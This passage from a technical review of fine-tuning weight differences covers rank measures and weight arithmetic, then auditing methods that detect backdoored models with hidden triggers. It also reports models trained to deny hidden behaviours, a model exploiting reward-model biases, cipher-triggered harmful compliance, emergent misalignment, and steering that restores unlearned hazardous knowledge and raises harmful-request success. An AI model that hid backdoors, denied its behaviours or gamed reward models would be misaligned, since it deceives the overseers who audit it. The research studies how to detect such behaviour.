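If a chat model went through both stages, nearly all of its chat vector therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning. One of the two 8% cases, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, looks odd because its difference nearly matches that of a supervised run from the same base in both size and direction. The two kinds of training may have led to the same solution, but subtracting the wrong base from both models would also produce this match.

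It is easy to subtract the wrong pretrained model by mistake. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed pretrained model, but 0.995 with a checkpoint from late in pretraining. Subtracting the main release still gave a difference that looked normal on a common measure of rank, and only the cosine similarity between the two full sets of weights revealed the error.

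Rounding can also distort small differences. Developers usually release weights in bf16, which has eight significant binary digits, so a small enough change is lost. In the reinforcement learning stage of the same OLMo model, 52% of the entries in the weight difference are exactly zero, and only 3% of its singular values are larger than rounding alone could produce.

### Three claims about rank

Discussions of fine-tuning often run together three claims:

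- Training restricted to a low rank can teach a model the task.
- Unrestricted training produces a low-rank weight difference.
- A low-rank part of the weight difference carries the behaviour.

Any of these could be true without the others. The evidence for low-rank training is the strongest, since LoRA works well in practice, even at rank 1 for some personality traits. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to earlier experiments where training a small number of parameters gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. It also cites studies in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on classification and chat but fell behind on harder tasks such as writing code. These results show that a low-rank solution often exists, but unrestricted training may find a different solution, because many changes to billions of weights can produce similar behaviour.

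### Are full fine-tuning differences low-rank?

The rank of a weight difference depends heavily on how it is measured. Let pᵢ be the share of the difference's squared size that lies along its i-th singular direction. The stable rank is 1/p₁, so it depends only on the strongest direction's share. The participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², gives weaker directions somewhat more influence. The entropy effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. Of two simpler measures, one counts the singular values above 1% of the largest, and the other counts the directions needed to reach 90% of the squared size.

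For example, a matrix might have 101 singular values, one equal to 10 and the others equal to 1. The direction with singular value 10 accounts for half of the matrix's squared size. The table gives this matrix's rank on each measure, followed by Altaf's results for the small pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B after full fine-tuning on 10,000 instruction examples. Those results are percentages of the highest possible rank.

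| Measure | Toy matrix | Weight difference | Random matrix | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 101 | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 89 | 81.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Directions for 90% of squared size | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 38.1% | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 2 | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Full fine-tuning differences are neither low-rank nor random. Without the random matrix for comparison, a reader could conclude from the 97.3% that fine-tuning changed the weights evenly in all directions, or from the 9.7% that it changed them mainly in a few. The strongest direction has 4.2% of the squared size, seven times its share in a random matrix, but most of the rest is spread over many weak directions. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion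 weights. The stable ranks of their weight differences were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of random matrices, while the simple count stayed between 91% and 99%.

### Random differences of the same size

Some studies compare the rank of the whole weight matrix, W, before and after training. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that the entropy effective rank of W hardly changed when pretrained models became chat models, and took this as a sign that chat training is superficial. Altaf tested this reasoning on Qwen3-0.6B by replacing its chat vector with random numbers while preserving the size of the change to each matrix. A second version kept the chat vector's singular values and randomised only the directions. Altaf measured performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

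| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random difference (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base + real difference (the chat model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The random differences ruined the model but changed its effective rank by only half a percent. An unchanged rank therefore can't be used to judge how much training changed a model, or even whether the model still works. The singular values of the difference are little more informative, since a difference with exactly the same singular values as the real one did nearly as much damage as plain noise. The real difference was useful because of its directions.

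These results look very different from those for GPT-2 Large, where adding a random vector as large as the toxicity vector had no measurable effect. The Qwen chat vector comes from much heavier training and is probably much larger relative to the weights. Solving a problem in several steps is also more easily disrupted than predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. A random control has to match the particular difference under study, because a random vector that is harmless in one model may damage another.

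Wu and colleagues had also proposed shrinking the weak directions of a chat vector, with the effective rank as the cut-off. In Qwen3-0.6B, this cut-off leaves 98.9% of the vector's squared size unchanged, and Altaf measured no benefit. Multiplying the entire chat vector by about 0.75 worked better on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%. This gain may not carry over to other tasks. Shrinking the vector further, to about two-thirds of its original size, lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 25.9% to 22.9%, though this drop could be chance.

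### Stable spectra and rotating directions

Qi and colleagues found that training barely changed the list of singular values of each weight matrix. The cosine similarity between the lists from before and after training was above 0.9999 on average in all 29 steps, even where the weights had moved by 29%. This measure isn't very sensitive, because the largest singular values dominate it. In the most heavily trained model, individual singular values moved by up to 8.6% of the largest one, on average across matrices.

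They then split each weight difference into three parts, using the singular directions of the original matrix as coordinates:

- The *diagonal* part makes existing connections between input and output directions stronger or weaker.
- The *off-diagonal* part connects existing input directions to different output directions.
- The *null-space* part reads from or writes to directions that the original matrix doesn't use at all. It exists only in matrices that are not square.

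The singular directions of the earlier toy matrix W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] lie along the axes. In the weight difference [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]], the first 0.5 is diagonal and strengthens the connection from the first input to the first output. The second 0.5 is off-diagonal and adds a connection from the second input to the first output.

Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part and tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 training steps that had originally improved the average score by at least a point, the score without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the answers of the 671-billion-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. It kept reconsidering its answers, and the word "Wait" appeared 172 times per answer instead of 46.

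The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A square matrix 4,096 wide has 4,096 diagonal entries out of nearly 17 million, so even a random difference would have almost nothing on the diagonal to remove. In most of these models, removing an equally large random part did no harm either. The only good support for the claim comes from a version of Qwen3-8B with an unusually large diagonal part, where removing that part lowered performance by 4.3 points and removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2.

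The survey also compared successive training stages and found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning moved the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the earlier change. In six of the twelve cases, it reversed a small part of that change, by more than chance would explain. When the two kinds of training started separately from the same base model, the resulting weight differences were more alike. The direction of a weight difference therefore depends on the order of training and can't be predicted from the methods alone.

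### When one direction carries the skill

A small part of a high-rank difference could still produce most of its effect. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reported this for reasoning. They kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's weight difference, scaled it up to the size of the whole difference, and added it to the base model. When the differences came from reinforcement learning, these rank-1 models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Differences from supervised fine-tuning and from training on another model's answers needed many more directions.

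The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper also describes it as a share of the gain. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, a rank-1 model at 59.4% has 99% of the accuracy but 94% of the improvement. It matters more that the experiment enlarged the strongest direction to match the size of the whole difference. If that direction has 4% of the squared size, it has to become five times as strong, since √0.04 is 0.2. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is enough when amplified. Other strong directions also improved reasoning when tested alone, so the skill isn't found only in the first.

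Cai and colleagues call these reinforcement learning differences approximately low-rank. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the weak directions have almost all of the squared size, so the strongest direction has too little effect unless it is enlarged. The descriptions differ partly because Cai and colleagues were comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They found the reinforcement learning differences more concentrated, which doesn't make them low-rank in absolute terms. In their survey, Qi and colleagues found the same contrast for Llama 3 8B, where the average stable rank of the weight differences was 64 after supervised fine-tuning and 20 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Mistral 7B was an exception, with an average of 20 after supervised fine-tuning and 27 after preference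 learning.

The tail also seems to affect what a model can do. Ye and colleagues reduced five trained reasoning models to their rank-1 versions and tested them on abilities outside mathematics. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 53.4% to 46.7% at following precise instructions, from 86.5% to 83.4% on general knowledge and from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety test. Most of the other models declined in a similar way, but a Llama model that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning improved on the safety test, from 45.2% to 66.1%. They conclude that the tail preserves these abilities. However, the rank-1 models not only lack the tail but also have a remaining direction several times stronger than in the originals, and either change could have caused the losses.

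Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, traced the difference in concentration to one step in the algorithm. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems. The effective rank fell during reinforcement learning at every learning rate they tried, but began to rise after about 25 steps of supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates.

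They then changed the supervised method into the reinforcement method one ingredient at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers made little difference to the pattern. The pattern changed when they subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same question from each answer's reward, so that training rewarded better-than-average answers and penalised the rest. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, this subtraction cancels much of what answers to the same question have in common. It also weakens the random part of the training signal, which would otherwise spread the weight change over more directions. Low effective rank can therefore come from the training algorithm, and it doesn't show that reasoning itself is a simple, one-dimensional change.

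### Intruder dimensions

A LoRA adapter has no long tail, because its rank limit forces the whole change into a few directions. In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues found an effect of this limit when they compared the strongest singular directions of fine-tuned matrices with all the singular directions of the original ones. Nearly every strong direction had a close match after full fine-tuning, but some matched none of the originals after LoRA training. They called these unmatched directions *intruder dimensions*.

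A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Such a direction can exist even though the original directions together span the whole space. For example, a direction made of equal parts of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Intruders appeared in Llama 2 7B adapters up to at least rank 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics. Reducing the intruders' singular values after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and hardly affected performance on the new task. Intruders therefore contribute to forgetting, although LoRA models in these experiments usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones.

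Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears in a given layer. In the notation used here, the critical scaling coefficient is

α* = θ̄ / σ₁(ΔW)

where σ₁(ΔW) is the largest singular value of the adapter's weight difference and θ̄ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of the original matrix. For a square matrix, 1/θ̄ is the average of z / (z² − σᵢ²) over all the original singular values σᵢ, with z just above the largest. Singular values close to the top contribute the most, so a matrix with many of them has a low threshold. The formula assumes that the adapter's strongest direction has no special relation to the original ones.

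To test the formula, Xie and Alanwar scaled 18 adapters up and down and recorded the scale at which intruders appeared, in 9,840 scans of individual matrices. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82% of the scans. Assigning every matrix its own adapter's median threshold would score 83%, but that rule needs the measurements in advance and can't distinguish between matrices in the same adapter. Given one matrix with intruders at normal strength and one without, the formula ranked the pair correctly 89% of the time on average. Real intruders usually appeared at scales 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, partly because trained directions are not randomly placed.

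The threshold also helps predict how far one can scale an adapter before it damages the model. The table shows the median measured threshold for three adapters and the perplexity on Wikipedia text at normal and double strength.

| Adapter | Median threshold (α) | Perplexity at α = 1 | Perplexity at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
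| Mistral-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 |

Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity first rose to 1.5 times its base value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold, so no single value of α is safe for every model. The formula depends only on the size of the new direction, so it gives the same threshold for subtracting an adapter as for adding it, but Xie and Alanwar tested only addition.

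Most of the damage in Mistral came from the layers past their threshold. Strengthening only those layers raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while a change of equal size in the other layers raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama the gap was only about 1.5-fold. Limiting the strength of the Mistral adapter with the formula cut forgetting by 62% without reducing its performance at mathematics. A uniform reduction to the same average strength worked about as well, so the main benefit came from making the adapter weaker overall.

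Full fine-tuning stays below the threshold because it spreads a similar amount of change over many more directions. The participation ratio of the weight difference was about 385 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical layer, the strongest new direction in the weight difference had less than a hundredth of the strength needed to create an intruder.

### Steering along a high-rank difference

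Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, show that a high-rank weight difference can steer a model well, so full fine-tuning can be a useful source of such differences. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 and 32 billion weights to solve competitive programming problems. A program can be correct but too slow, for example because it tries every possibility. It then passes tests with small inputs but exceeds the time or memory limit on large ones.

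Each training run rewarded programs for passing all tests up to a chosen input length, from 100 characters to no limit. A low limit made the reward loose, so it accepted slow programs that a stricter reward with a higher limit would reject. Within each experimental setting, the runs started from the same model and differed only in this limit. Subtracting the strict model's weights from the loose model's gives a paired difference for the tendency to write slow programs.

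The reward alone had a clear effect. The failure rates below are for hard problems, and the last column covers all difficulties. Each figure is the average of three runs of the 32-billion-weight model without tools.

| Reward based on | Exceeded time or memory limit | Wrong answer or crash | Solved, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% | 61.6% |

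The strict reward halved the number of slow programs on hard problems, but wrong answers became more common. Some of the slow programs also had bugs that the time limit had hidden. The trade-off remained after the team reclassified those programs.

Models on the line between the weights of a loose model (α = 0) and a strict one (α = 1) reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required a separate training run for each reward. Above 1, the models produced fewer slow programs and more wrong answers than the strict model, and below 0 the trend reversed. For the 32-billion-weight model with a Python tool, the share of solved problems stayed nearly constant from α = −0.5 to 1.5. At more extreme values, the model increasingly ran out of space before it finished an answer. The usable range was narrower for the 7-billion-weight model.

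Correct programs became faster too. At α = 2, they ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's, across 141 problems that both models solved. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. A judge model attributed about half of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures. Although the overall score stayed constant along the line, the set of problems the model could solve changed considerably. Of the hard problems, 24% were solvable at every α and 47% only at some.

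The weight difference behind this control is spread over many directions, so it is not low-rank. In each layer, the ten largest singular values account for only 10 to 19% of the squared size, and the top 20% of directions account for less than 80%. The difference is still far from random, because the ten largest singular values of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix account for only about 1%. It is also spread almost evenly over the layers. An equal split would give each of the 64 layers 1.56% of the squared size, and only the first two fall clearly below that.

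The effect on behaviour is much less evenly spread across layers. Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models with some layers from the loose model and the rest from the strict one. Exchanging the first or last quarter of the layers barely changed behaviour. Exchanging the middle half reproduced the entire shift, and eight layers near the centre accounted for about half of it. A map of where weights changed would not have shown this, so finding where a persona adapter acts also requires interventions like these.

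This is strong evidence that weight arithmetic can strengthen or weaken a behaviour beyond anything seen in training, even when the weight difference is not low-rank. However, correctness changed along with speed, so the arithmetic did not change one behaviour alone. The two runs also differed in only one aspect of their reward, whereas two sets of personality dialogues are likely to differ in more than the labelled trait.

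### Similar spectra, different behaviour

Two models can learn different things and still have weight differences with spectra of the same shape. Altaf showed this with preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Altaf trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 10,000 such pairs, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first copy favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is close to guessing.

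The two weight differences were almost indistinguishable. They were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as those of two runs with correct labels (0.28). The learned preference was fairly weak and the test used only one small model, so a stronger preference might produce a clearer difference.

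Other training data gave equally uninformative spectra. In the same model, fine-tuning on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code produced stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4% respectively. The most concentrated difference, at 4.2%, came from Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, which contain almost nothing to learn except how common each word is. A trait vector with a few dominant directions may therefore encode very little about the trait. Finding out what it encodes requires examining what those directions do inside the network or testing the model's behaviour.

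## Reading behaviour out of a weight difference

An analyst who has both models but not the training data can often find out which topic or habit fine-tuning added. It is much harder to find the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, or the purpose behind a group of related behaviours. Both tasks are harder than matching an adapter to one of several known datasets, because the analyst has no list of possible answers.

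### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for inputs that produce unusual activations along the singular directions of ΔW. Their method, Weight Watch, has four steps:

1. Compute the weight difference and its singular directions for two matrices in every layer. These are the matrices that write the results of the attention block and the feed-forward block back into the model's main stream of activations.
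2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix. That makes 40 per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers.
3. Run ordinary user messages through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a later input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as more messages arrive. If n ordinary messages come in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum for a given direction is 1/n, and so is the chance that it sets a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, 256,000 messages bring this limit down to about 1%. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual message often sets new maximums or minimums in many directions at once.

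Most of the tests used models with a backdoor, a hidden rule such as "comply with harmful requests if the message contains a secret trigger phrase". The others used "unlearned" models, trained to forget a subject, and Weight Watch had to flag questions about that subject.

| Fine-tuned model | Target inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
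| Backdoor, LoRA, several trigger words | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning (five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's headline range for backdoors, 93% to 100%, excludes one model with a result of 67%. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the normal ranges had already widened to include them. Zhong and Raghunathan got a much better result with other trigger words. On the five reinforcement learning models, an alternative method without access to the weights caught at most 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate.

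In one of those five models, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, so an analyst who checked only the strongest would have missed it.

The same directions can be used to steer the model. If an activation a is unusual along a direction u of length 1, Weight Watch replaces it with a − (a·u)u, which has no component along u. For example, if u = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). With this change, the model that had unlearned hazardous biology regained 77% of its original score on that subject. Steering combined with a short addition to the prompt also raised the success rate of harmful requests to another unlearned model from 9.6% to 82.1%. In both cases, the training had suppressed much of the ability without erasing it.

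Zhong and Raghunathan then examined three released chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million chats through each model and collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring chats for every direction. GPT-5.1 described what these chats had in common. It mentioned emoji in its descriptions of 26 Qwen directions, but only one OLMo direction and two Llama directions. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method therefore found a real habit of Qwen's, although the counts did not predict the order of the other two models.

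All three models also had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of the sampled examples were of this kind. The directions match the data poorly for other subjects. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the sample, but no direction's description mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a subject can appear in the data without changing the model's behaviour much. Many of the descriptions are also vague, and about half to two-thirds include the word "multilingual".

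This kind of audit can only reveal behaviours that occur in the chats. If none of the million chats contains a backdoor's trigger, the audit will miss the backdoor.

### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to question a fine-tuned model about how it was changed. Fine-tuned models usually can't answer questions about their training reliably, so the method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an extra LoRA adapter that helps them do so. The team first creates thousands of weight differences whose content it knows. It adds each one in turn to the base model, together with the adapter, asks the model to describe the difference, and trains only the adapter to produce the correct description. It then adds the trained adapter to a model with an unfamiliar weight difference and asks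 for a description in the same way.

If M is the base model and A the adapter, the combined weights are

(M + ΔW) + A = (M + A) + ΔW

On the left, the adapter helps a fine-tuned model describe itself. On the right, M + A is an interpreter that takes the weight difference as input. The two descriptions are equivalent because the order of addition doesn't matter.

The first test used 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with a different hidden topic. For example, one made the model bring up basketball only when the message began with a particular code number. The interpreter trained on 4,660 of these adapters and then had to name the topics of the other 100. In the second test, each adapter trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the interpreter had to produce the headline, which appeared in none of the stories. A judge model rated how similar each answer was to the truth, from 1 to 5.

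| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the changed model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask 20 questions; another model guesses | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| The same, with the trigger in each question | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Have the model write a story; another model summarises it | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
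| Interpreter trained for this test | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Interpreter trained for the other test | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The interpreter did as well without the trigger as an analyst who had been given it. An AI agent that could question both the base model and the changed one did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. The advantage was smaller on news stories, because the model readily wrote a story about the event when asked.

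The main weakness is that each interpreter learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of weight difference. As the last row shows, an interpreter trained on topics was almost useless for headlines, and vice versa.

Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to report the trigger, a code number, instead of the topic, but the interpreters got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. The researchers suggest that this task is harder in principle. A model can reveal a topic by producing just some of the hidden behaviour, but to reveal the trigger it may have to work backwards from a circuit that only checks whether the trigger is present. This is like recovering a password from a program that can only accept or reject guesses.

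The topic interpreter, which was trained only on rank-1 adapters, had mixed results on fully fine-tuned models. It scored 4.58 on versions of Gemma3-4B but 2.75 on versions of Qwen3-4B, even though asking the Qwen models questions with the trigger still revealed the topic almost every time.

### Broader interpreters

Much of the failure to generalise seems to come from small models and narrow training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Llama 3.3 70B with a much wider range of behaviours, including role-plays, odd habits and backdoors. They also added a second training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, the share of correct descriptions rose from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion.

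The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained to deny them. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that analyses the model's internals.

The adapter's reports were often incomplete. One test model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes that don't need it. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but its answers never included the habits' shared aim. Nine other models would comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the answers given with the adapter showed that the model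 would comply with harmful requests, but no answer mentioned the cipher.

These adapters may not read the weight difference itself. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on a base model that already had one of the hidden behaviours, so the weight differences used in training did not contain it. With the adapter, the model still reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning had added the behaviour later and 0% without an adapter. They tested only two behaviours, but the result suggests that the adapter partly helps the model report its own tendencies, wherever they came from.

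Analysts of real models will often look for unplanned side effects. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests differed from its base model's. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in 13 categories. The adapters worked to some extent even for models and categories left out of training.

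Yoshida and colleagues also give their adapter more information. In a layer with weights W + ΔW, the usual design adds Wx and ΔWx before anything else can use them. They feed the two into the adapter separately, which generally improved the reports. However, when they traced the final verdict through the network, it depended mainly on Wx in the late layers. The weight difference could still have affected the verdict, because changes in earlier layers had already altered x by that point.

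### How much of a trait is constant

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether adapters work mainly through the constant part of their effect, ΔWμ, or through the part that varies with the input. They trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models and estimated the average input μ from texts outside the training data. They then replaced the adapter's output at every matrix with the constant part in one version, and subtracted the constant part from it in the other.

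The table shows how much of the adapter's gain remained. For example, if a base model shows a behaviour in 40% of answers and the adapter raises this to 80%, a model that keeps 88% of the gain shows the behaviour in about 75% of answers.

| What the adapter teaches | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: a given language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
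| Reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Arbitrary rules: a letter cipher or lookup table | 74% | 26% |

Three of the four rows add up to more than 100% because either part alone can produce some of the same behaviour. For reasoning and knowledge tasks, the second column also depends on the method used to remove the constant part, and two other methods left 75% and 84% of the gain.

The 88% result supports the idea that a trait is mostly a shift in one fixed direction, and that the base model determines how the shift affects each answer. However, the shift is a separate vector at each adapted matrix, and a typical model has hundreds of these matrices. Traits here also include answering in a particular language or format, which is probably simpler than being agreeable.

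The constant part is also not the same as the strongest singular direction. If σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW, and vᵢ and uᵢ its input and output directions, then

ΔWμ = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ·μ) uᵢ

Each output direction contributes its singular value multiplied by the component of the average input, μ, along the matching input direction. Suppose the first singular value is 3 and μ has a component of 0.1 along its input direction, while the second singular value is 1 and the component is 2. The contributions are then 0.3 and 2, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes more. To find the constant part, an analyst therefore needs typical text to estimate μ as well as the weight difference.

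The constant account fits LoRA better than it fits unrestricted training. When Gröger and colleagues removed the rank limit, the constant part's share of the effect's squared size rose from 90% to 95%, but the share of the gain on traits that it preserved fell from 87% to 69%. The varying part evidently matters more to the traits than its small share of the squared size would imply.

Besides the trait, the constant part will also contain anything else the training dialogues share, so an analyst still needs a control adapter or a paired difference.

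### When the dominant axis is incidental

Chopra (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that the main axis along which fine-tuning changes a model's activations often has little to do with the task. Chopra fully fine-tuned four copies of Google's small chat model Gemma 3 1B, on logic, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. To find the axis from activations rather than weights, Chopra ran the same texts through each model before and after training, subtracted the activations, and took the direction in which these differences varied most.

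To interpret the axis, Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features with short descriptions. A judge model sorted the features closest to the axis into categories such as reasoning, safety and code. In a late layer, "collateral" (unrelated trivia) was the largest category for all four tasks, with 5 to 7 of the 10 or 11 features for each task. In an early layer, it was clearly the largest only for mathematics.

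The finding does not necessarily contradict the constant-part experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Chopra removed the constant part by subtracting the average activation difference before looking for the main axis. That axis therefore shows the main way the effect varies between tokens, which could be incidental even if the average effect is relevant. The judge also had instructions to choose "collateral" whenever a feature seemed unrelated to any assistant skill, which may have inflated that category. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the largest direction in an analysis of fine-tuning represents what the training was for.

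### A persona subspace in the activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) argues that the bad examples activate the model's existing representation of a reckless character.

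To find that representation, Nadaf had the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of these differences formed a small subspace for each of four domains, and the four subspaces overlapped heavily. Nadaf did all this before any fine-tuning, then intervened on both activations and weights.

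| Measurement or intervention | Made on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the subspaces of the four domains | Activations | Overlap of 0.51, against 0.0008 for random subspaces |
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | Activations | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0%; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model | Activations | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% |
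| Remove it from a fine-tuned model during use | Activations | 36% of the misalignment disappears |
| Compare how three misaligned models shifted | Activations | Similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters |
| Remove it from every weight update during training | Weights | 26.6% misaligned answers, against 26.7% |
| Subtract it from a finished weight difference | Weights | No reduction |
| Remove it from the fine-tuned model's output matrices | Weights | Misalignment returns at the same injected dose as before |
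| Keep training out of another subspace, built from finished weight differences | Weights | Preference for misaligned answers falls by 0.54, against 0.15 for a random subspace |

The activation experiments are strong evidence that the subspace matters, especially because random subspaces had no such effect. But removing the subspace during training also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, not just its tendency to behave like one everywhere.

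Subtracting the same subspace from the weights changed very little, because it accounted for only 0.3% of the finished weight difference. One likely reason for this small share is that fine-tuning alters earlier steps of the calculation, and later layers turn these alterations into activations in the persona subspace. An analyst who knows a trait's direction in activations therefore can't assume that the weight difference writes directly along it.

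These failures don't rule out weight editing in general. All three attempts to apply the activation subspace to weights translated it in the same simple way. The edit in the last row of the table used a subspace from the weight differences themselves and had an effect, but it also made the model worse at portraying bad characters on request. Nadaf has not tried removing that subspace after training. All the results come from one model with 14 billion weights.

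### What output scores already reveal

An analyst may need only the scores that a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and not the weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores between the base model and the fine-tuned one. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages. At each position, it subtracts the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens that gained the most. It then returns the tokens that appear most often on these lists.

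A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, for example, gives higher scores to words about baking and professional technique even on unrelated pages. These words may still be far too unlikely to appear in its replies, so the scores can reveal more than a conversation. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with a method based on average activation differences, mixing increasing amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixing ratio, and an AI investigator that had its word list made better guesses about the training.

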